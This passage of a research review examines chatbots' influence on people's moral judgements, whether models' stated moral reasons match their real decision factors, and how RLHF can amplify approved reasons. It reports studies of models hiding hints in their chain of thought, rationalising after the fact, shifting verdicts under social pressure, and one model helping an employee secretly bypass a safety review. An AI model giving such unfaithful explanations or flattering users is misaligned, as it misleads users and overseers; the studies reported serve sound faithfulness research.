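The second study had 274 American participants and added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. People who talked to the outcome chatbot scored 0.67 higher on U and about the same on D.

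### Copying verdicts would produce the same scores

People seem to have learned their chatbot's way of reasoning, but its verdict may also have influenced them, because the chatbots' principles lead to different verdicts. Reasoning from outcomes should favour smothering the baby to save the townspeople's lives, and reasoning from rules should oppose it. The verdict and the reason therefore changed together, as they did in Myers and Everett's first study.

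Suppose the person with C = 0.90 and I = 0.60 ignores the outcome chatbot's reasons but copies its verdict in 30% of the dilemmas. The chatbot rejects harm that makes things worse, so C rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.93. It accepts harm that makes things better, so I falls to 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. U rises from 0.30 to 0.51, but D stays at 0.42 / 0.49 = 0.86. D would be the same if this person copied any other share of the verdicts below 100%.

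Now suppose the same person copies 30% of the verdicts of the rule chatbot, which rejects harm every time. C again becomes 0.93, but I rises to 0.72, so D rises to 0.91 and U falls to 0.21.

Lyu's second study shows this pattern. The first study does too, although the fall in U among people who talked to the rule chatbot was not statistically significant. People who copied some of the chatbot's verdicts without considering any reasons would therefore seem to have acquired its way of reasoning. This is a realistic possibility, because Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice was just as influential without its argument.

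The ten dilemmas in which doing harm leads to the worse result could help to separate the two explanations. Both chatbots should reject the harm in these cases, one because killing is wrong and the other because it would make things worse. Comparing how often each chatbot's users rejected the harm would help show whether the kind of reason matters when the verdict is the same. Lyu and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could do this without a new experiment.

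### Did people internalise the arguments?

Lyu and colleagues use "internalisation" to mean that people come to accept a view privately, instead of going along with the chatbot in the moment. The groups still differed after two weeks, when no chatbot was present, which supports this interpretation. Both groups had talked to a chatbot and judged the dilemmas the same number of times, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

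However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas on all three occasions. Someone who had discussed the crying baby dilemma and settled on an answer could have remembered it two weeks later. The researchers chose a two-week gap partly to reduce this problem, but people are fairly likely to remember a conversation about smothering a baby. A final session with unfamiliar dilemmas would have shown whether participants had learned a new way to judge cases or only remembered their answers.

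Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about, because a chatbot making the same kind of argument 20 times is easy to notice. People sometimes give the answers they think researchers want, and waiting two weeks doesn't remove this pressure if the same researchers ask the same questions.

Neither study included a neutral chatbot for comparison. The first had no control group, and the controls in the second talked to nobody, so it is unclear how much of each group's change came simply from discussing the dilemmas. Even an ordinary chatbot might not be neutral. Himmelreich (2026) found in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem 99% of the time when asked whether the act was "morally permissible". When the question began "Should I", it gave that answer much less often because it tended to refuse to advise.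 An unmodified GPT-4o might therefore push people towards judging by outcomes or leave them to decide, depending on how they asked.

### From dilemmas to policies

The chatbots in Lyu's second study were meant to discuss only the dilemmas. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a near-total ban on private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, on scales from 1 to 7.

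Lyu and colleagues report that the rule chatbot, by raising D, reduced agreement with ten of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. This lowered agreement by an estimated 0.52 points for abortion rights and 0.22 points for the gun ban. The outcome chatbot did not significantly affect support for any policy by raising U.

The researchers had predicted this difference. They argue that people who think in terms of rules prefer to keep things as they are because they are reluctant to endorse a change that might violate an important value. People who think in terms of outcomes may still disagree about which policies have good outcomes, so encouraging people to think this way won't necessarily move them all in the same direction.

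But these are indirect effects, which researchers calculate by multiplying the chatbot's effect on D by the association between D and people's views on a policy. Suppose that a chatbot raises D by 0.6 points, and that people who score one point higher on D support a policy 0.5 points less. The indirect effect is 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3. There could be an indirect effect of this size even if people who talked to the chatbot supported the policy as much as the control group did, because the chatbot might also have raised support in some other way. Comparing the groups' average support would test more directly whether the chatbot changed people's politics.

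The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but couldn't randomly assign their D scores. Religious people, for example, might score higher on D and also oppose abortion, assisted dying and legal prostitution for religious reasons. The association between D and views on those policies would then partly reflect religion, and the calculation would overstate the chatbot's effect.

### Five-minute conversations

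*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that used more ordinary wrongs. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After each rating they spoke with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the event again.

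For four of the events, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants rated all eight events again about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Average ratings of the control events hardly changed.

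The chatbot's effect is hard to separate from regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat them. The control average wouldn't show this drift, because high ratings moving down would cancel out low ratings moving up.

Teng and colleagues therefore compared high ratings with high control ratings, and low ratings with low ones. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved more than the comparable control ratings, for both leniency (p = .045) and strictness (p = .008), so the immediate effect is probably real.

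Teng and colleagues' evidence that the persuasion lasted is less convincing. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings was shrinking. Comparing the first ratings with the follow-up ratings, separately for high and low ones, would show how much of the chatbot's effect was left.

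The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of each kind of moral reason, because the chatbot mixed them. Its instructions to argue for strictness mentioned both foreseeable harm and the obligations that come with a person's role. Its instructions to argue for leniency mentioned the wrongdoer's motives and whether the consequences could be reversed.

Conversation doesn't always change people's minds, either. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a 266-person experiment on debating controversial topics with an opinionated chatbot. Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's moved towards theirs. Lyu's team checked that their chatbots kept to the assigned principles, but a chatbot that gives way when users object may not favour one kind of reason long enough to have much effect.

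### Short advice in Germany

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found that rule-based advice influenced people and outcome-based advice hardly did. In the dissertation's first study, 1,168 people, mostly German students, made choices in nine dilemmas. Before each choice, some participants received a few sentences of advice, supposedly from an AI or a human moral expert, although ChatGPT had written all of it. The others received no advice. Wolff dropped one dilemma because nearly everyone chose the same option.

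The AI's rule-based advice multiplied the odds of choosing the rule-based option by 1.75. Its outcome-based advice multiplied them by 0.98, where 1 would mean no effect. For a typical participant and dilemma, the chance of choosing the rule-based option was about 42% without advice, 56% after rule-based advice, and 42% after outcome-based advice. Advice from the human expert had nearly the same effects.

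This is compatible with another of Wolff's results, that people followed the two kinds of advice about equally often, because people can follow advice without being influenced by it. Around 58% would have chosen the outcome-based option without any advice, so if 58% also choose it after an adviser recommends it, the advice has not influenced them.

Wolff suggests that arguing for a sacrifice draws attention to the harm, which makes people resist. All the advice in the study included an argument, so it couldn't test this. The explanation also fits poorly with the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which advice to push swayed people even when it included an argument.

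Two of the eight remaining dilemmas, whether to take a train or a bus and whether to take a scenic route, weren't moral ones, and none of their options seems rule-based. Results for the six moral dilemmas alone would be a better test. But Wolff's fourth study found a similar imbalance in a different way. Participants chose before receiving advice, and in sacrificial dilemmas they were especially likely to abandon an outcome-based choice when the advice opposed it.

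Differences in how the two studies measured moral judgement probably don't explain why Wolff's outcome-based advice failed and Lyu's outcome chatbot succeeded. When causing harm gives the better result, the share of people who reject the harm is (1 − U) × D. Lyu's outcome chatbot raised U and left D about the same, so this share should have fallen, and a simple count of decisions like Wolff's would also have shown the chatbot's influence.

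Repetition is a more plausible explanation. Lyu's participants heard one principle applied to 20 cases and could raise objections. Wolff chose the kind of advice at random for each dilemma, so the same adviser might argue from duty in one case and from outcomes in the next. That could make the adviser seem inconsistent, although it is unclear why this would weaken only the outcome-based advice. The studies also used different dilemmas, and outcome-based advice may work better in some than in others. Nobody has yet compared single pieces of advice with long conversations about the same cases.

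### Different arguments for the same policy

In all these experiments, the kind of reason either changed along with the verdict or wasn't controlled. Few studies with language models vary the kind of reason but keep the verdict fixed, but Sheen (2025) did this for a policy question in *Durable attitude change using active processing*. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, using outcome-based arguments, rule-based arguments, emotional appeals or stories with different groups. Participants could reply three times. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead.

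The study began with 632 Americans, of whom 350 remained after 18 weeks. Sheen had predicted that rule-based arguments would be more persuasive than outcome-based ones, partly because Balafoutas and Rezaei (2022) had found that rule-based arguments motivated charitable donations better. All four approaches increased support at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable effect.

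Sheen also found that people who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. This may suggest that people weren't persuaded by internalising the argument. The argument could still have convinced them at the time, though, because people can keep a conclusion after forgetting how they reached it.

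## Do a model's stated moral reasons show why it decided?

A chatbot's stated reasons can persuade people even if those reasons had nothing to do with its recommendation. Suppose a user asks what to say about a friend's project and mentions being tired of pretending to like it. The chatbot recommends honesty and cites a duty to be honest. If it would have recommended praise had the user not mentioned being tired of pretending, that remark helped produce the advice, and an explanation that mentions only duty leaves out part of the cause.

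In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, even if it doesn't describe every calculation inside the model.

A model's explanation can be faithful even if readers find it unconvincing or its reasoning is wrong. Samway and colleagues asked models whom a self-driving car should save, and some of the published answers illustrate this. Given a choice between two criminals and two women, one model wrote that the choice was essentially random and that it would select the first group presented. Few people would find this persuasive, but it would be faithful if the model really did favour whichever group came first. In another answer, a model chose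 to save two men instead of two boys, partly because the men supposedly had a longer life expectancy. That reasoning is wrong, but the model may still have relied on it.

Barez and colleagues list soundness among their conditions for a faithful chain of thought, though they accept that a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning accurately. Treating soundness and faithfulness separately is clearer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the explanation reflects how the model reached it.

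### Changing one feature at a time

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer, so researchers change one feature of the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that feature.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man with a compassionate personality, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If age or skills had determined its choice, it should have kept choosing the 26-year-old. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 often cited age and skills but never gender.

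Matton and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They measure how far changing a feature shifts the model's answers by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the gender swap, it is:

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

They also measure how often the explanations imply that the feature mattered. The explanations never implied that gender did. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across all the features in a question. It is high when a model mostly cites the features that have the largest effects.

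The same test works for moral decisions. Suppose an AI has to say which of two patients a doctor should see first. Patient A is a company director whose condition is getting worse, and patient B is a homeless man whose condition is stable. The AI picks A in 90 of 100 runs and explains that a delay would do A more harm, which is an outcome-based reason. A researcher then makes A homeless and B the director, without changing anything about their health. These are three possible results, with made-up numbers:

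| Runs that pick A after the swap | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | Social status made no difference |
| 60 of 100 | Status mattered, but so did something else, perhaps A's condition |
| 10 of 100 | Status largely decided the answer, and the explanation is misleading |

Even the 90 would not confirm the AI's explanation, because the AI might favour the patient who comes first in the question. To test the explanation, the researcher would have to make B the patient who is getting worse and see whether the AI switches to B.

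A rule-based reason leads to different predictions. If the AI says that A arrived first and that patients should wait their turn, reversing the order of arrival should change its answer, but a small change in A's health should not. An AI that refuses to push the man off the footbridge because killing is wrong should still refuse if pushing him would save 100 people. Researchers can therefore test which kind of reason better describes an AI's decisions if they can find cases where the two kinds lead to different verdicts.

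In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran half of this test on ten models. They asked each model to rate the urgency of children's emergency cases from 1 to 5, then to rate each case again with one fact added, such as unstable housing or a lack of insurance. They told the models to ignore such facts. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating after 16% of the additions, and a version the researchers had trained on triage cases did so after 5%. Some added facts were as ordinary as having private insurance, so part of the change may come from adding any text at all.

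The models gave only ratings, so the experiment can't show whether their explanations would have mentioned the influence of housing or insurance. Omar and colleagues, whom Aljohani and colleagues cite, found that patients' housing and income changed nine models' recommendations for emergency care without any medical justification. An explanation of such a recommendation that mentioned only symptoms would be unfaithful.

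In ordinary use, it is harder to know which feature to change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, then reruns the prompt with various edits. One model was willing to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone reading the conversation would be unlikely to suspect that an instruction to be honest was the cause.

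### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway and colleagues had models either reason before making a decision or decide first and then write a post-hoc explanation, and compared what they wrote. In each of 640 cases, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups the car will kill. The groups had one to five people, who differed in age, gender, social status or fitness.

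Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into the sixteen types. The researchers then subtracted the share of rule-based reasons from the share of outcome-based ones. A score of −1 would mean that all the reasons were rule-based, and a score of 1 that all were outcome-based. These are the averages across models:

| Cases | Reasons before the decision | Reasons after the decision |
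|---|---|---|
| All | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that models favour rule-based reasons in their chains of thought and outcome-based reasons in their post-hoc explanations. The reasons did shift clearly towards outcomes after the decision (p < .001), but those given before it were almost evenly balanced overall. Assuming every reason was one of the two kinds, about 53% were outcome-based before the decision and 62% after it. The earlier reasons leaned towards rules only in the cases about gender and social status.

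There is some reason to think that the chain of thought contains a model's real reasons and that its later explanation is a rationalization. A language model produces each word from the text that precedes it, so stated reasons can influence a decision only if they come before it. Samway and colleagues also found that when a model reasoned before deciding, its stated reasons were more closely related to how often it saved the larger group.

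A model can give a true account of its decision even if it writes the reason afterwards, and a reason it writes beforehand can have no bearing on what it decides. In one published answer, a model choosing whether to save five men or five homeless people wrote that it might be marginally preferable to save the group with the higher social standing, but then chose to save the homeless people.

The models' decisions also changed with the order. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Models may therefore have used a different way of deciding in each order, and the reasons they gave could accurately describe their decisions in both. Oddly, models gave fewer outcome-based reasons when they reasoned first, even though they saved more lives in that order.

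Samway and colleagues suggest that models deciding before they reason rely on associations from their training, such as those between kinds of people and their value to society, and then construct an outcome-based justification. The difference could also arise because someone defending a choice mostly mentions considerations that support it, whereas someone still deciding also mentions some they will reject. Gemini labelled the types of reason in the text, so the mix could change even if the model decided for the same reasons both times. The researchers also had to change a heading in the prompt from "Scratchpad" to "Reasoning", because models kept reasoning first under the original heading.

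The shift suggests that no single underlying process determines the reasons models state, but it can't show which account, if either, is true. Comparing only cases in which a model made the same choice in both orders would at least remove the effect of changed decisions.

Reasoning first doesn't always make models favour rules. Samway and colleagues compared six pairs of similar models. In each pair, one model was trained to reason at length, and the other was an ordinary model asked to reason before deciding. In five of the six pairs, the model trained to reason gave more outcome-based reasons. The balance between rule-based and outcome-based reasons also varied between stages of training.

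### Which reasons count as rule-based?

The score depends on how accurately Gemini sorted the reasons. Samway and colleagues compared its labels with human ones and reported an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum and both wrong and missed labels lower the result. They checked only answers that two models gave after reasoning, so it is unclear whether Gemini sorts post-hoc explanations as accurately.

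Even perfect agreement with human labels wouldn't settle how to classify borderline types of reason. The researchers count saving the vulnerable as rule-based, but they count saving the weaker person to improve everyone's chance of survival as outcome-based. In one answer, a model chose two homeless people over two executives because homeless people may lack the resources to recover from an injury. This is a prediction about what will happen to them, yet all four labels Gemini gave the answer are rule-based.

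Reclassifying a type of reason changes the score by twice that type's share, because one side loses that share and the other gains it. The 0.178 gap between the two orders would disappear if the reclassified reasons made up 8.9 percentage points more of the reasons given before the decision than of those given after it. Samway and colleagues could check this by reclassifying the disputed types and recalculating both scores.

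Many answers also mix several kinds of reason. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral questions in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical traditions, including those based on duties and on outcomes. The tradition with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of answers.

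This makes the models' reasoning sound more erratic than it was. The leading tradition typically received only about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch. The instructions also told models to consider multiple perspectives at the third step, where all three models moved towards outcomes. Mixing traditions may even improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues made models keep to one tradition, and accuracy on moral benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. A model that cites both a duty and an outcome may be accurately reporting that both affected its decision.

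### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most of the general evidence about chains of thought comes from questions with known answers, which make it easier to tell when a hint has misled a model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whatever answer the models had given.

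In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason before answering. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign that the model has reported what influenced its answer.

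In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the rate was 53.9%. These hints matter most for moral advice, because users often reveal which answer they would like.

Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Final answers may also leave out the hint because they are shorter than the thinking text. Either way, a user who reads only the answer won't learn that the hint influenced it.

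These rates depend on the method used to classify the cases. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases produced rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Models can also disclose some hints more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Models may be more likely to mention a hint when it takes work to use. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave a wrong answer directly, while a complex hint required a calculation to find it. The researchers measured how often models followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often they gave the same wrong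 answer with no hint.

For simple hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always disclosed them. This fits the idea that a model must write out any steps it can't complete in a single pass, where readers can see them.

Moral advice is probably more like the simple hints. A model can recommend what the user seems to want without a long calculation, so it doesn't have to mention that influence in its written reasoning. But Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often mentioned hints they could have decoded without writing anything down. Models seem to disclose influences partly out of habit, and that habit may differ between moral and scientific questions.

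Hint tests are an imperfect guide to a model's overall faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a model might omit a hint but correctly report other considerations that contributed to its answer. The tests also cover only the influences that researchers planted. Karvonen and colleagues found unfaithful chains of thought without planting anything, though a few examples can't show how common they are.

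A model can also misdescribe its own method when it has no embarrassing influence to leave out. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. A model asked about a moral decision might similarly give the reasons that people usually give.

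### Moral verdicts that change under pressure

If a moral principle produced a verdict, changing something irrelevant to the principle should not change the verdict. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models moral questions with two possible answers, then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one answer, with no explanation of why it was right.

On moral questions, models that had given the benchmark's answer abandoned it 37.1% of the time when the claim opposed it, and models that had disagreed with the benchmark switched to its answer 36.8% of the time when the claim supported it. On factual questions, the rates were 31.8% and 40.2%, so models switched more often towards the benchmark's answer than away from it. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models change their moral answers under pressure regardless of whether the change would be an improvement.

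However, the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If their own judgements bore no relation to the benchmark, there is little reason to expect them to favour its answers under pressure. The stronger finding is that mere claims about other people's opinions changed so many of the models' moral answers. Models abandoned between about 10% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 68% (GPT-4o mini) of the answers that had matched the benchmark. All nine are older models, and the rates for current ones could be quite different.

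Deferring to experts can be reasonable, but a faithful explanation would then mention the experts. Kim and Flanigan didn't measure whether the models' explanations mentioned them.

Models can also change their verdicts after talking to copies of themselves. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable, with the odds of a higher rating about 80% greater than when the models judged alone.

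Human groups show a similar shift, which one study attributed to greater sensitivity to outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues instead found that the model groups became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial, depending on the model. Someone who saw only the more utilitarian verdicts would therefore often be wrong to conclude that the models had become more sensitive to outcomes.

A preprint, *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026), goes further and proposes that models engage in "adaptive rationalization", choosing an ethical framework to justify whatever conclusion suits the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave recommendations for 5,000 invented workplace cases. When resources were scarce, the models were 12 percentage points more likely to endorse a proposed action and 6.7 points more likely to use utilitarian reasoning. Rule-based reasoning rose by 2.4 points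 when the stakes were high, and reasoning about virtue or justice rose by 4.4 points when the case emphasised fair procedures.

These shifts in reasoning are small, and a model with consistent principles could also produce them, because scarcity makes the results of a decision more pressing and a case about procedures invites reasons about fairness. Better evidence of rationalisation would be a model that cited fairness when it supported the recommendation but ignored equally relevant unfairness when that counted against it. The preprint also reports substantial agreement between human raters (kappa = 0.71), but it states that only one rater judged each response, and agreement can't be calculated from single ratings.

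Stated reasons can also be too uniform to explain particular decisions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored more than 600 answers from 13 models on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The models used much the same high-minded language about stealing food, breaking promises and killing one person to save others. If a model would appeal to human dignity whatever it decided, we can learn little from that appeal about why it made a particular choice.

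Reasons and choices were broadly consistent in most models, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models combined reasons from Kohlberg's higher stages of moral development with choices that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of lower stages. This mismatch is weak evidence that the stated reasons don't show why the models decided, because the stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at the same stage can choose differently. For example, someone could appeal to universal principles either for or against stealing medicine to save a life.

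### People's explanations after the fact

People's moral explanations aren't always faithful either. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. Part of his evidence was moral dumbfounding, in which people keep to a judgement they can't give a reason for. The best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many people still call it wrong after an experimenter has rejected all their reasons.

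*Reasons or Rationalisations* describes a 2015 objection by Royzman and colleagues that some people do have reasons for condemning the act. Some don't believe that nobody in the story suffers, and others think that violating a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself. When Royzman and colleagues left out everyone who endorsed either reason, only four of 53 participants seemed dumbfounded. Only one still did after interviews that pointed out inconsistencies in their answers.

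McHugh and colleagues reply that people can endorse a reason without having based their judgement on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat agrees, but the crowd isn't why he said no.

They showed the story to 110 people and excluded only those who endorsed one of the two reasons and had also mentioned it without prompting. Of the 52 who remained, eight said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Under the criteria of Royzman and colleagues, only 14 people would have remained, and none would have been dumbfounded. Another result supports the stricter standard of evidence, because 12 of the 22 people who thought there was nothing wrong with the act had endorsed a reason that should have led them to condemn it.

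Dumbfounding seems to happen, but it is fairly uncommon, and people who can't think of a reason while filling in a questionnaire may still have one. Haidt's broader claim doesn't depend on dumbfounding, because people who give a reason may have found it after making up their minds.

McHugh and colleagues propose checking whether people apply a reason consistently in different situations, much as researchers test a model by changing one feature at a time. The test is easier to run on a model because researchers can start a new conversation for each version of a case and repeat it hundreds of times. A person who has just put the company director ahead of the homeless man will probably recognise the same case with their positions swapped, and may try to appear consistent.

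## Can training teach a model to give the reasons that win approval?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. Someone comparing two answers can see each recommendation and the reasons given for it, but not how the chatbot arrived at it. If people tend to prefer one kind of reason, training could make a chatbot give that kind more often, even if those reasons have nothing to do with how it decides.

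Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training can teach a model to choose between rule-based and outcome-based reasons according to which wins approval. But the mathematics of training suggests that a small preference for one kind of reason could be enough to teach this, and there is good evidence of a similar process with flattery.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text and usually also to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Human raters then compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Suppose both answers tell a user to be honest about a friend's project, one because the friend will otherwise waste another year and the other because friends owe each other honesty. A rater who picks the second answer has also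 picked a kind of reason, perhaps without meaning to.

People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

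If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, A's score must be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), which is about 0.41.

The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the chatbot from drifting too far from the starting model, developers subtract a penalty from the average reward that training aims to maximise. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting models, so a smaller β makes it weaker.

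This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give in slightly different notation:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

### How a small preference grows

Consider only answers that recommend telling the friend the truth. The verdict is the same, so it adds the same amount to every score and cancels out when we compare two answers. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the rule-based version when nothing else differs. Dividing the trained probability of a rule-based answer by that of an outcome-based one gives:

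odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If 60% of raters prefer the rule-based reason, training multiplies its odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that started with an even mix would then give the rule-based reason about 98% of the time. If only 51% of raters preferred it, the model would still give it about 60% of the time.

These are the shares of rule-based answers after training for other values of β, again starting from an even mix:

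| Raters who prefer the rule-based reason | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model's answers match the raters' preferences. Smaller values exaggerate those preferences, because a model that always gives the more popular reason wins more comparisons than one that gives it 60% of the time. The result also depends on the model's mix of answers before training. If only 1% had been rule-based, training with β = 0.1 and the same 60% preference would raise that share to 37%.

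This calculation does not depend on how the model reached its verdict. If the chatbot recommended honesty only because the user sounded tired of pretending, an answer that cited a duty of honesty would earn the same reward as if that duty had been the real reason for the recommendation.

A preference about reasons can also change verdicts. Suppose a model recommends pushing the man off the footbridge half the time, and 90% of its answers pair pushing with an outcome-based reason or refusing with a rule-based one. The other 10% are split equally between the reverse pairings. If raters don't care about the verdict but 60% prefer rule-based reasons, training at β = 0.1 would make the model refuse to push 89% of the time. Refusing would become more common only because it usually came with the kind of reason most raters preferred.

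### Why real training may differ from the formula

These figures assume that the reward model has learned raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neither holds in practice. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and limits on computing power and on the model itself keep training from reaching the optimum. The value of β also means little on its own, because doubling all the reward scores has the same effect as halving β.

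Answers in real comparisons usually differ in length, tone and accuracy, and often in verdict, as well as in the kind of reason they give. A reward model might therefore not learn a small preference for rule-based reasons, or it might score those reasons highly when raters preferred the confident wording that came with them.

Random errors by raters would weaken the effect but not remove it. If three in ten choices were recorded backwards, a 60% preference would appear as 54%. At β = 0.1, training on that 54% preference would still produce rule-based reasons in 83% of answers.

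A reward model's scores can also reflect preferences that didn't come from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They compared the scores the models gave to possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models to words about individual achievement, such as "success". On positively worded questions, the Llama-based models also ranked moral words about fairness and authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

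In one case, a developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same preference data, and the top answers were still variations of "Love" for one and "Freedom" for the other. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to substantially reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama when they trained their own reward models.

Scores for single words are weak evidence about full moral explanations, and neither fairness nor care fits neatly with rules or outcomes. But in the formula, an error of 0.41 in a reward model's scores has the same effect as a 60% preference among raters. A chatbot could therefore learn to favour a kind of reason that its raters don't prefer.

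### Moral reasons before and after preference training

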